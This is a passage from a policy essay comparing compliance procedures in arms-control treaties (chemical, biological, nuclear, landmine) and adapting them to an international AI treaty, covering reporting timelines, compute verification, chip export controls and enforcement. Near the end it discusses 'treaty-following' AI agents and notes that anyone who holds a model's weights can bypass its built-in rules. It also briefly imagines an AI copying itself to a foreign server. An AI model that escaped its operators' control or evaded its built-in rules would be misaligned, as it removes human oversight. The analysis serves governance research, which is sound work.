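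Syria did none of the three things. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). Asharq Al-Awsat reported a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. It was the first suspension in the organisation's history, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

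Syria lost its vote in The Hague seven years after the first reports, and the penalty was slight. A government that was fighting for survival and had gassed its own towns was unlikely to give up its remaining weapons to get that vote back. Syria still did not cooperate, and the Council later wrote of "more than 11 years of obstruction" in the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

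The fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 changed Syria's conduct. The new government opened sites and archives, and inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Newsday reported that Assad's government had admitted to chemical weapons at 26 locations and that the OPCW suspected about 100 more. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

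Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing everything the Council had asked for. In November 2025 the Conference relaxed this condition, letting the Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and declared in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration were still open at the end of June, as Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Here, as under the Montreal Protocol, cooperation seems to have counted for more than completing every requirement.

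The suspension did not stop Assad, but it may still have been useful, because it put a finding on record and gave the new government something to recover by cooperating.

### The poisonings attributed to Russia

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain gave Russia until the end of the following day to explain itself. Article IX allows ten days, and Trapp notes that Britain's demand did not follow the treaty's procedure. Britain pursued the case mainly as a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW only to confirm which chemical had been used. The OPCW's laboratories did so, without saying who had used it. The following year the parties added Novichok agents to the treaty's list of chemicals subject to inspection.

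States did use Article IX after Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, was poisoned in August 2020. Laboratories working for the OPCW found a Novichok-type nerve agent in samples taken from him in Germany. Russia was the first to invoke the article. Al-Bab (2020) reported that Russia asked Germany for consultations that October, and that Germany questioned the legal basis and said its privacy law protected Navalny's medical records.

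A year later, 45 states put formal questions to Russia and gave it the ten days the treaty allows for a reply (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). Russia replied in two days with a 235-page collection of correspondence, press articles and German parliamentary questions, along with questions of its own (Meier and Kelle, 2021). Britain, Germany, France and Sweden answered Russia's questions, and Russia then circulated its *Assessment of the Responses of the United Kingdom, Germany, France, and Sweden* (Russian Federation, 2021).

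Russia replied, but the exchange clarified nothing. A duty to reply quickly helps when the other state has made a mistake or has a useful explanation, but a state that denies everything can also meet the deadline. The 45 states could have gone on to request a challenge inspection. However, they would have needed to know where in Russia to look, and an inspection that found nothing would have suited Russia very well.

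Two years after Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, five European states accused Russia of murdering him with a lethal chemical weapon, according to FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW has never suspended any of Russia's rights. But Kohanets's *Ukraine Elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026–2028* reports that Russia has failed to win a seat on the Council three times in a row, most recently in November 2025, when Ukraine won one. The other parties have thus kept Russia off the Council through ordinary elections, which did not require them to agree on a finding first. Exclusion from the Council was one of the measures they imposed on Syria under Article XII.

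Russia and Ukraine also accuse each other of using chemicals on the battlefield. The Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog* reported that in May 2024 the OPCW called both sides' claims "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine has since asked for an investigation, and more than 2,500 of its wounded have reported symptoms of chemical exposure, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*.

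### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Article V requires parties to consult each other about problems, and Article VI lets a party complain to the Security Council.

In the clearest failure of detection in arms control, the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, ran a huge secret weapons programme throughout the treaty's first fifteen years. An accidental release of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons plant, the Soviet government blamed bad meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that it took defectors to expose the programme. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

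Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have used its formal consultation procedure twice. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. The parties met, and a group chaired by Britain collected comments from governments. The group reported that it could not reach a definite conclusion because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. *The International Settlement of Disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention* identifies Russia's 2022 request as the second use. Russia claimed that the United States was running military biological research in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine rejected the charge, and the meeting ended without agreement.

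Russia then became the first state to complain under Article VI. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of all fifteen Security Council members to investigate. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. Most governments seem to have thought the accusation baseless, but because the treaty had no inspectors, there was no good way to clear the accused.

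From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol to strengthen the system with declarations, visits and an organisation like the OPCW. The talks ended in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to consider compliance and verification again. The group works by consensus and had not agreed on a mechanism by the end of 2025.

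### The nuclear Board and the Security Council

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but the procedure for handling a breach is set out elsewhere, in the IAEA's Statute and in each state's safeguards agreement (the contract under which inspectors account for its nuclear material). If the inspectors report a problem, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors can find by majority vote that the state has not complied. The Board then calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the non-compliance to the Security Council.

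Unlike the Montreal and Paris committees, the IAEA Board can act on evidence from its own inspectors, even if the state objects. The agency cannot impose sanctions, as Wasil and colleagues explain, but the Security Council can, and its sanctions bind every UN member. The Board's finding can therefore lead to penalties rather than assistance, unless a permanent member vetoes them.

North Korea was the first real test. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples from its reprocessing plant and worked out that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea then refused them access to two sites where they expected to find the missing waste. In April 1993 the Board found the country in breach and reported it to the Security Council. Detection and decision took about a year, faster than in any other case in the table.

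The consequence was weak, as the Security Council only called on North Korea to comply. The next year, the United States negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, a considerable achievement for what was essentially a bargain with an offender. It collapsed in 2002 over evidence of a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the treaty. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the UN does not accept that withdrawal as legitimate. The Board reported North Korea again in February 2003, but the Security Council imposed no broad sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006. North Korea has since conducted five more tests.

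Iran concealed its enrichment work until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. The Board waited three years before finding Iran in breach, while Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate a solution. The Board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and sanctions began that December. The sanctions probably helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran limited its enrichment and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

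On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the finding almost certainly did not cause it. But the attack left the Board's procedure no time to work and made violations harder to detect. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, which could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

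The 2015 deal included an unusual procedure for restoring UN sanctions through the Security Council. If one of the remaining participants complained, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a single permanent member could use its veto to bring them back but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which weakens their effect. In November the Board demanded information about the missing uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an arrangement for renewed inspections. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the agency had still not verified where the uranium was.

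The Board does not treat all offenders alike. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium, some of it almost to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant or refer the case. South Korea had cooperated and the quantity was trivial, but South Korea was also an American ally. Because the Board is made up of governments, it can weigh all of these factors, whether or not they are good reasons for leniency.

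### Private commissions between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union gave no outside body a role in their bilateral treaties. From 1972 they took compliance questions to joint commissions of diplomats, military officers and engineers, which met in private and decided by consensus. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and, from 1988, its own inspectors. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and monitored the trucks leaving it, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount.

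The commissions handled technical problems well. In the 1970s the Soviet side complained that American shelters over missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. The Soviet Union admitted in 1976 that it was late in dismantling some old launchers, and finished within months. Wasil and colleagues report that the two sides also resolved their disputes under the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons. Privacy probably helped, since officers could discuss secret equipment without giving the other side material for propaganda.

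Resolving larger disputes depended on politics. The commission argued for years about the Krasnoyarsk radar without result. In 1989, as relations improved quickly, the Soviet government conceded that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

The INF Treaty ended because of a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001, so the United States relied on intelligence that it was reluctant to publish. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations of its own. The commission had only two members, each with a veto, so it could not decide who was right. The United States gave notice of withdrawal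 in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, failed in another way. The two governments paused inspections during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. The treaty's commission had not met since October 2021. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia non-compliant, and a month later President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would respect the limits, but neither could inspect the other. The United States withheld data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, calling these steps lawful countermeasures. The steps left both sides knowing less, as retaliation over an unfiled AI report would, and Russia did not resume participation. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

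### Missed deadlines for landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention resembles the environmental treaties more than the nuclear ones. Article 8 allows parties to demand clarification and send a fact-finding mission, but they have never sent one. They prefer to work through a committee on "cooperative compliance", created in 2014, that talks to governments about alleged use of mines.

Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a party must clear its minefields within ten years, but the other parties can grant extensions. They have granted dozens, in exchange for a plan and regular reports. Britain asked for ten more years in 2008, when it had not begun clearing the Falkland Islands. It was heavily criticised, started the next year and finished in 2020. Britain could pay for the work without great difficulty, so the criticism evidently did more than the extra time to get the mines cleared.

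The Mine Ban Convention gives states four years to destroy their stockpiles of antipersonnel mines, with no extensions. Belarus, Greece and Turkey all missed their deadlines in March 2008. Turkey finished in 2011. Belarus had more than three million mines of a type that is dangerous to destroy, and finished in 2017 with European Union funding. Greece had less reason for delay but still had mines to destroy in 2024.

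The Mine Ban Treaty's patient approach to compliance did not stop states that felt threatened from leaving. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. They broke no rule, since the treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice. Ukraine could not do the same, because a party that is at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for.

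### Why the ICJ clauses stand unused

No state has taken a dispute to the ICJ under an arms-control treaty's own clause. The Marshall Islands relied on optional clause declarations in its case over nuclear disarmament. Australia and New Zealand relied mainly on a 1928 agreement about settling disputes when they sued France in 1973 over nuclear tests in the Pacific. France had never joined the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. It did not appear before the Court but announced that it would stop such tests, and in 1974 the judges held that the promise was binding and closed the case.

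Weak clauses are the main reason. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty, New START and the Mine Ban Convention do not mention the Court. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America require both sides' consent before a dispute can go to the Court. A state that has hidden nerve gas is unlikely to let a court examine the evidence. The abandoned protocol on biological weapons would have mentioned referral to the Court, as Sims shows, but its negotiators had not settled whether the parties to a dispute "shall" or "may" take the steps it described.

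The one clause with more force is Article XVII of the IAEA Statute, which sends unresolved disputes about the Statute to the ICJ unless the states concerned agree on another method. It does not cover the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it is of little use for proving that a state has tried to build a bomb. The standard safeguards agreement provides for arbitration instead, but exempts the IAEA Board's most important finding, that it cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The drafters evidently did not want a suspected state to delay a referral to the Security Council by starting legal proceedings.

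Even with a better clause, the accusing state might not sue. Its evidence often comes from spies and satellites, and it would have to show that evidence to the judges and the other side. It also usually wants quick access to a site, which inspectors can provide sooner than a court.

An advisory opinion would avoid the problem of consent. A suitable question arose under the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2018, when the parties disagreed about whether the treaty allowed the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. It was a legal question and involved no secret evidence. The parties settled it by a vote instead, and the losing side has disputed the investigators' authority ever since.

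## How the two routes could be adapted to AI obligations

Parties that missed their targets under the ozone treaty were usually unable to meet them, whereas governments that hid chemical weapons broke their obligations deliberately. An AI treaty could face both kinds of failure, sometimes in the same country, so a procedure that works for one of its obligations may be useless for another.

The table sorts six likely obligations. The answers are rough judgements about a treaty that started work today.

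| Obligation | Likely cause of failure | Can others detect it? | How soon could harm follow? | Can anyone undo it? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report training runs | Incapacity or unclear rules | A missing report, yes; a false one, with difficulty | Months | Mostly, since a late report still has some use | Assistance, and a ruling on unclear terms |
| Notify others of incidents | Incapacity or embarrassment | Often only if victims or staff speak up | Hours or days | No, once the warning is too late | Assistance beforehand |
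| Test models | Incapacity | Whether tests took place, yes; whether they were any good, less easily | Weeks | Only while the developer controls every copy | Assistance, and a ruling if a state refuses to test |
| Secure model weights | Incapacity | Usually only after a theft | Days | No | Assistance beforehand |
| Stay below a compute limit | Choice, or a disputed count | In large declared data centres, partly | Days to months | Partly, by deleting the model | Inspection, then a ruling |
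| Not build a banned system | Choice | Poorly | Possibly at once | Possibly not | Neither route |

Testing is one of the obligations that even rich states would need assistance to meet. A government could fail to test a model properly because nobody yet knows how. MIRI's *Summary* of research on verification notes that in 2026 AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

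AI incidents are harder to detect from abroad than nuclear accidents. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident, and within five months governments had adopted a convention on early notification. An AI system that has copied itself to a foreign server, or helped someone design a pathogen, produces no fallout for other countries to detect. A compliance committee can help a state set up an office that would learn of such incidents, but it can do little if the office does not report them.

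Stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are an even clearer case. The ICJ could order State A to improve its security, but no order would recover every copy. The court could help more with the compute limit, by settling how to count operations and ordering a state to stop an ongoing violation. Neither route offers much protection against a government that secretly builds a banned system, and if MIRI is right that superintelligence would cause human extinction, a later judgment could not be enforced.

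### The missing report, day by day

State A's missing training-run report is among the easiest of these breaches to handle. Suppose the report was due on 1 January, and the AI treaty has the Montreal Protocol's time limits and an ICJ clause with no waiting period. State B immediately complains to the committee and also writes to State A, so that a dispute exists. State B sues at the ICJ a month later, as The Gambia did.

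The last column estimates how many times a leading developer would update its best model in the meantime, assuming one update every 44 days. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found that average for five American and four Chinese companies since April 2026, down to a third of the earlier interval, according to 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026).

| Day | Compliance committee | ICJ | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
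| 0 | State B complains | State B writes to State A | 0 |
| 14 | The secretariat forwards the complaint | | 0 |
| 30 | | State B sues and requests provisional measures | 0 |
| 103 | | The Court decides on the request | 2 |
| 105 | State A's answer is due | | 2 |
| 180 | The file reaches the committee | | 4 |
| 306 | The Conference of the Parties decides | | 7 |
| 840 | | Judgment, at the speed of *Nicaragua v. United States* | 19 |
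| 2,595 | | Judgment, at the speed of *The Gambia v. Myanmar* | 59 |

The later figures assume that the 2026 pace continues, which nobody can know. The interval is shorter for the industry as a whole. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counted 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the first 265 days of the year, or one every 19 days.

By the time State A had to answer, most users would probably have moved on from the model in the missing report. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported that most AI traffic in data from the cloud company Vercel goes to models less than two months old. The model's abilities would also have spread. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If the report was meant to warn other governments of a dangerous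 ability, it would be of little use after day 120.

Both routes would still have some use. State A owes a report every year, and a decision on day 306 could still lead it to submit the next one on time. The Court might well refuse provisional measures over a late report, because State B would struggle to show irreparable harm, but it might at least order State A to preserve its computer logs.

### A faster timetable

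Most of the committee's delay comes from waiting for a complaint, an answer and an annual meeting. An automatic trigger would remove the wait for a complaint. The secretariat could open a case on day 1, State A could have ten days to reply, and a technical panel could report by day 30. The Conference of the Parties could let the committee arrange help and issue a caution between meetings, but keep stronger response measures for itself.

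A poor state may miss the ten-day deadline for the same reason it failed to submit its report. Missing an early deadline should therefore lead to an offer of help, and stronger measures should follow only if the state still does not respond.

A legal ruling could come faster too, if the question is narrow enough. When one state detains another's ship, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can order its prompt release on payment of a bond. The Tribunal's rules require a hearing within 15 days and a judgment within 14 days of the hearing's end. Japan applied on 6 July 2007 for the release of the *Hoshinmaru*, a fishing boat that Russia had seized, and the Tribunal ruled on 6 August.

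An AI treaty could create a similar arbitration procedure for simple questions, such as whether State A owed a report and whether it filed one. If State B asked for a ruling as soon as the panel reported, it could have one by about day 61. That would still be more than one model update late, but 245 days before the Conference's decision in the slower timetable. The Tribunal is quick because it does not decide whether the fisherman broke the law, so a similar procedure would not suit an accusation of a secret military run, which would require a finding on whether the state broke the treaty.

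Arbitrators would need the power to order provisional measures. Under the law of the sea convention, a state can get such an order from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea before the arbitrators take office. In April 2019 Ukraine asked the Tribunal to order Russia to release three naval vessels and their 24 crew, and the Tribunal did so 39 days later. Russia did not attend the hearing and missed the deadline for complying. It released the men that September in a prisoner exchange and returned the ships in November, so the order may have helped but was not enough on its own.

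Advisory opinions suit questions that affect every party, such as whether training a model and later refining it count as one training run. They are slower, with the Court taking seven months over its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory and 28 months over the climate opinion. A treaty can require parties to accept an opinion. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities says that the UN and its members must accept an opinion on a dispute between them as "decisive", and in 1999 the Court gave such an opinion on Malaysia's treatment of a UN investigator. An AI agency with permission from the General Assembly could request opinions on the same terms. The EU, which cannot be a party to an ICJ case, could then take part in the advisory proceedings.

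### Who establishes the facts

Judges cannot easily tell how many operations a training run used, and the government delegates on a committee may not be able to either. The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan deals with a similar difficulty by sending listed technical questions to a neutral expert and legal ones to a court of arbitration. The expert's decision on a technical question binds both states and the arbitrators. When Pakistan objected to India's Baglihar dam, a Swiss engineer took the case as neutral expert in May 2005 and ruled in February 2007 that the design needed some changes.

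The division works only if the states agree on which kind of question they are disputing. In a later dispute over two other dams, Pakistan wanted to go to the court and India wanted to go to the expert. From 2022 both the court and the expert worked on the dispute, and India boycotted the court. State A's case would invite the same disagreement, because an engineer cannot add up the operations in a run without deciding whether refinement is part of it. The treaty could let the panel calculate the total with and without refinement and let the arbitrators decide which total applies.

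A standing panel would be quicker than an expert chosen for each case, and its members would learn from one dispute to the next. Parties might also want it to revise the limits as the technology improves. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel meet regularly to do this, and point out that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold without full parliamentary approval. But Finke warns that experts may weigh the risks of AI differently from governments, which could see the panel as a threat to their sovereignty. It would be safer for one body to find facts and another to change the rules. Otherwise the same people could lower the limit and then calculate State A's total.

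### What verification can show now

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimated whether states could verify different kinds of agreement today or only after five years of serious effort. Rules about the computations inside data centres would need the five years. One workable scheme would require special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate computing facility that all sides had inspected and trusted. Rules about AI weapons would still be hard to verify after five years.

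Inspectors could begin some checks almost at once, such as visiting a data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that giving inspectors generous access of this kind can often make up for missing technology, although most of the methods they survey still need years of research.

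Counting chips does not show what they were used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for their use, in which an operator logs its chips' work, lets inspectors rerun parts of it, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for an hour) are too few for a forbidden run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting raw evidence for such checks by recording the data that enter and leave a group of chips.

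The lower the limit on the size of a run, the more complete the log must be. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. At half speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million of them, so to rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for about 94 percent of the year's chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes only about 560,000, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.9 percent, which leaves almost no room for faulty records.

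Hidden data centres are a greater problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and concluded that finding undeclared chips is the first task to become impossible as the limit falls. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remain feasible at lower limits, because only a few companies make the advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them. But researchers could not trace hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, of the world's estimated 20.2 million leading AI chips to any owner.

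Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A hidden site just below that size, running at half speed, could pass the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a half days and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in nearly eight months. Informants might expose the site first, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 methods for checking limits on research, including some aimed at covert projects. For now, though, a committee could expect good evidence that a report was missing, some evidence that a declared data centre had broken the rules, and perhaps no evidence about a small hidden one.

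### Keeping secrets

A company's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and a military's are state secrets, so both will resist showing inspectors much. A voluntary assessment in 2026 shows how this can limit what outsiders learn. Between August and October, researchers from the evaluation group METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could refuse requests for information and remove passages before publication. The researchers said it had removed most of the evidence that mattered most to their conclusions, according to *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*, a Xinhua news agency report (吴, 2026). The public therefore has to take much of the finding on trust, which an opposing government would not do.

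Courts face a similar problem with secret evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to hand over naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the ICJ drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. An accused state that wanted to prove its innocence before the ICJ would also have to show its rival the data it was protecting.

The best available compromise is probably to let machines or a few cleared inspectors see the details and report only their conclusions to everyone else. Inspectors could rerun a sample of State A's work in the trusted facility that Harack and colleagues describe, and report whether it matched the log. This would keep the code private, but such a facility does not yet exist, and the accused state could attack the method, as Syria and Russia did with the OPCW's investigators. The parties would therefore have to agree on the method before any accusation arose. They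 could also let the arbitrators draw adverse conclusions from a refusal to cooperate, which would at least discourage secrecy.

### Answering for private laboratories

Companies carry out most large training runs, and international law does not usually treat a company's acts as those of the state where it operates. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, those acts can count as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its control. Otherwise the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, and the usual standard is due diligence, the care that a responsible government would take.

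In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ said that this standard requires states not only to adopt rules but also to show some vigilance in enforcing them and to exercise administrative control over public and private operators. In a 2011 opinion on deep seabed mining, judges of the law of the sea tribunal added that the standard rises with the risk of the activity and can change with new knowledge. They also held that rich and poor states sponsoring mining companies have the same basic responsibilities, partly to stop companies from setting up wherever supervision is weakest. In its climate opinion, the ICJ gave more weight to each state's means.

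AI companies could look for lenient governments as easily as mining companies can, and probably more easily, since they can rent computers abroad. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, calls this the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company develops a forbidden system in one country and profits from it in another. The treaty should therefore bind both the state that hosts the data centre and the state where the company has its headquarters. If only the host were responsible, an American company could use a data centre in a small country, and only that country would have to answer to the committee.

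Drafters would have to choose how much to demand of these states. Suppose State A passed a proper reporting law and a company lied to the government. If the treaty requires an accurate report, State A is in breach however hard it tried. Such a breach is easy to prove, but the rule is harsh on a government with few inspectors. If the treaty requires only due diligence, State A may have complied, but so may a richer government that has excellent laws and little wish to enforce them. Disputes over which government had been careful enough could take years.

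A list of minimum measures would be easier to apply. Each party might have to license large data centres, inspect them, employ a certain number of engineers and fine companies that file false figures. But the list would need regular revision, and it might not stop local officials from protecting a valuable employer. China had this problem in its campaign against air pollution, when the central government had to send its own inspection teams to provinces such as Hebei.

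### States that refuse the Court

The United States and China are unlikely to accept an ICJ clause, but both have accepted compulsory rulings elsewhere. When they joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), neither could opt out of its dispute system, and each has sued the other there. Staying out would have meant worse access to other countries' markets. An AI treaty could similarly require members to accept binding arbitration in order to get chips, shared safety tests or access to models.

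The WTO's later history is less encouraging. The United States blocked new appointments to its appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. In 2020 China, the EU and others agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, normally within 90 days. China has also rejected arbitration on subjects it cared more about, most famously the 2016 award against it over the South China Sea. The United States and China both seem willing to lose trade cases but have shown little willingness to lose cases about their security.

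The treaty could let parties opt out of the ICJ while requiring everyone to accept the committee, the technical panel and fast arbitration on reporting. A state that wanted to sue others at the ICJ would have to accept that it could be sued there too. This would leave the most serious accusations against the two leading powers to diplomacy, but those powers could not veto a finding that they had failed to report. They might still refuse to comply. The finding would be most useful to third countries deciding whether to sell them equipment or host their companies' data centres.

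### What assistance would buy

Assistance under the ozone treaty mostly paid for national offices and new factory equipment. A state that could not file an AI report would need a model law, secure reporting software, staff who understood data centres, and perhaps an extra year. For testing and security, it might need visiting engineers and access to a shared laboratory.

A levy on the users of the technology could help fund compliance. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing for a training run at the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $112 million, so a 1 percent levy would raise about $1.1 million. Levies on a few dozen such runs could support reporting offices in several countries, but not a large testing programme.

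Some kinds of help could make the problem worse. Harack and colleagues note that agreements to share knowledge or chips depend on the recipient being able to show that it is not misusing them. A poor state that received chips for testing models could also use them for training, and good security would protect a secret project as well as a lawful one. It would be safer to test the state's models at a shared laboratory and keep the chips there. Recipients may resent this, since many will join an AI treaty hoping to get the technology.

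Money would matter less to the countries with the biggest laboratories. They lack a reliable way to test models, and they could share the cost of research into one without trusting each other much.

### Cutting off chips and models

The ozone parties' strongest response to non-compliance was to take away treaty rights, and the obvious equivalent for AI is to stop selling chips to the offender. The narrow supply chain makes this practical for a small group of exporters. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Taiwan is not a UN member and China would object to its joining the treaty, so the parties would probably have to rely on export controls on the equipment and designs that TSMC buys.

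For a state that imports its chips, the loss could easily be large enough to change the result of the compliance inequality. It would affect China less, since China already faces American export controls, and the United States hardly at all, since American companies design most of the chips. Chips already installed would keep working, but parties could cover them through offline licensing, under which a chip stops working unless it receives a new permit. Finke mentions proposals for states to hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Such a system would act within hours, but military planners would see that a rival could shut down their country's chips, and any security flaw would endanger everyone.

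Withholding shared models is a milder measure. At the recent pace, an offender could download comparable models about four months later, so the penalty would have the most effect while the withheld models were new.

### The case for stronger enforcement

Grants, findings and judgments mostly come after a breach, and the worst AI breaches may cause irreparable damage. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want to make dangerous training runs physically difficult. Their "Compute Pause Button" combines hardware that limits what chips can do, a registry that tracks chips from the factory, and legal limits on production and export. They compare it to income tax, which employers deduct before paying wages because collecting it afterwards is harder. The comparison is a good one, but tax deduction could use existing payrolls, whereas much of the hardware for this system has yet to be developed.

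AI development is largely private and arms-control agencies deal with governments, so Pearce looks to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals for crimes such as genocide. Two of its features could carry over to an AI treaty. First, the ICC acts only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely, a principle called complementarity. Under an AI treaty, State A would have the first chance to punish a company that hid a training run, and an international body would step in only if State A failed to do so. This would give governments a reason to build competent regulators. Second, the ICC's members have detailed duties to help its investigations. Similar duties would be useful when the company, its engineers and its computers are in different countries.

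Pearce concedes that the ICC tries people and not companies, that illegal AI development may seem far less wicked than genocide, and that states are unlikely to give a criminal court power over it. The ICC's record adds to these doubts. It began work in 2002 and reached its first conviction in 2012. The United States, China and Russia are not members, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of its judges. In 2024 Mongolia, a member, hosted President Putin despite an ICC warrant for his arrest. A criminal court for AI developers does not look practical, but complementarity seems worth borrowing, perhaps with fines like those in the EU's AI Act, which go up to €35 million for prohibited uses.

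A more unusual idea is to have AI systems enforce the treaty themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. Such an agent would refuse if State A told it to start a large unreported training run. The idea becomes more relevant as agents do more of the work of building AI. 新智元 cites a report by Anthropic that its Claude model could lead 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

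The proposal would hold states legally responsible for their agents' acts through an updated reading of the 2001 articles on state responsibility. It mostly leaves out agents that private companies deploy, so it would miss many of the people who train large models. The agent would also have to interpret the treaty, and it might accept State A's argument that refinement is a separate run, unless a tribunal had already ruled on the point.

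Reliability is the bigger obstacle. Scher and Thiergart thought such agents might be feasible for 2024 systems after a few years' work, but extremely difficult for more advanced ones. MIRI adds that anyone who holds a model's weights can bypass its built-in rules, and a government that meant to cheat would hold them. Other parties would need inspections to confirm that State A was using the obedient version. Such agents could prevent careless breaches by honest governments, but preventing deliberate ones would still require the verification that the agents were supposed to make less necessary.

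### The case that strict terms would leave no treaty

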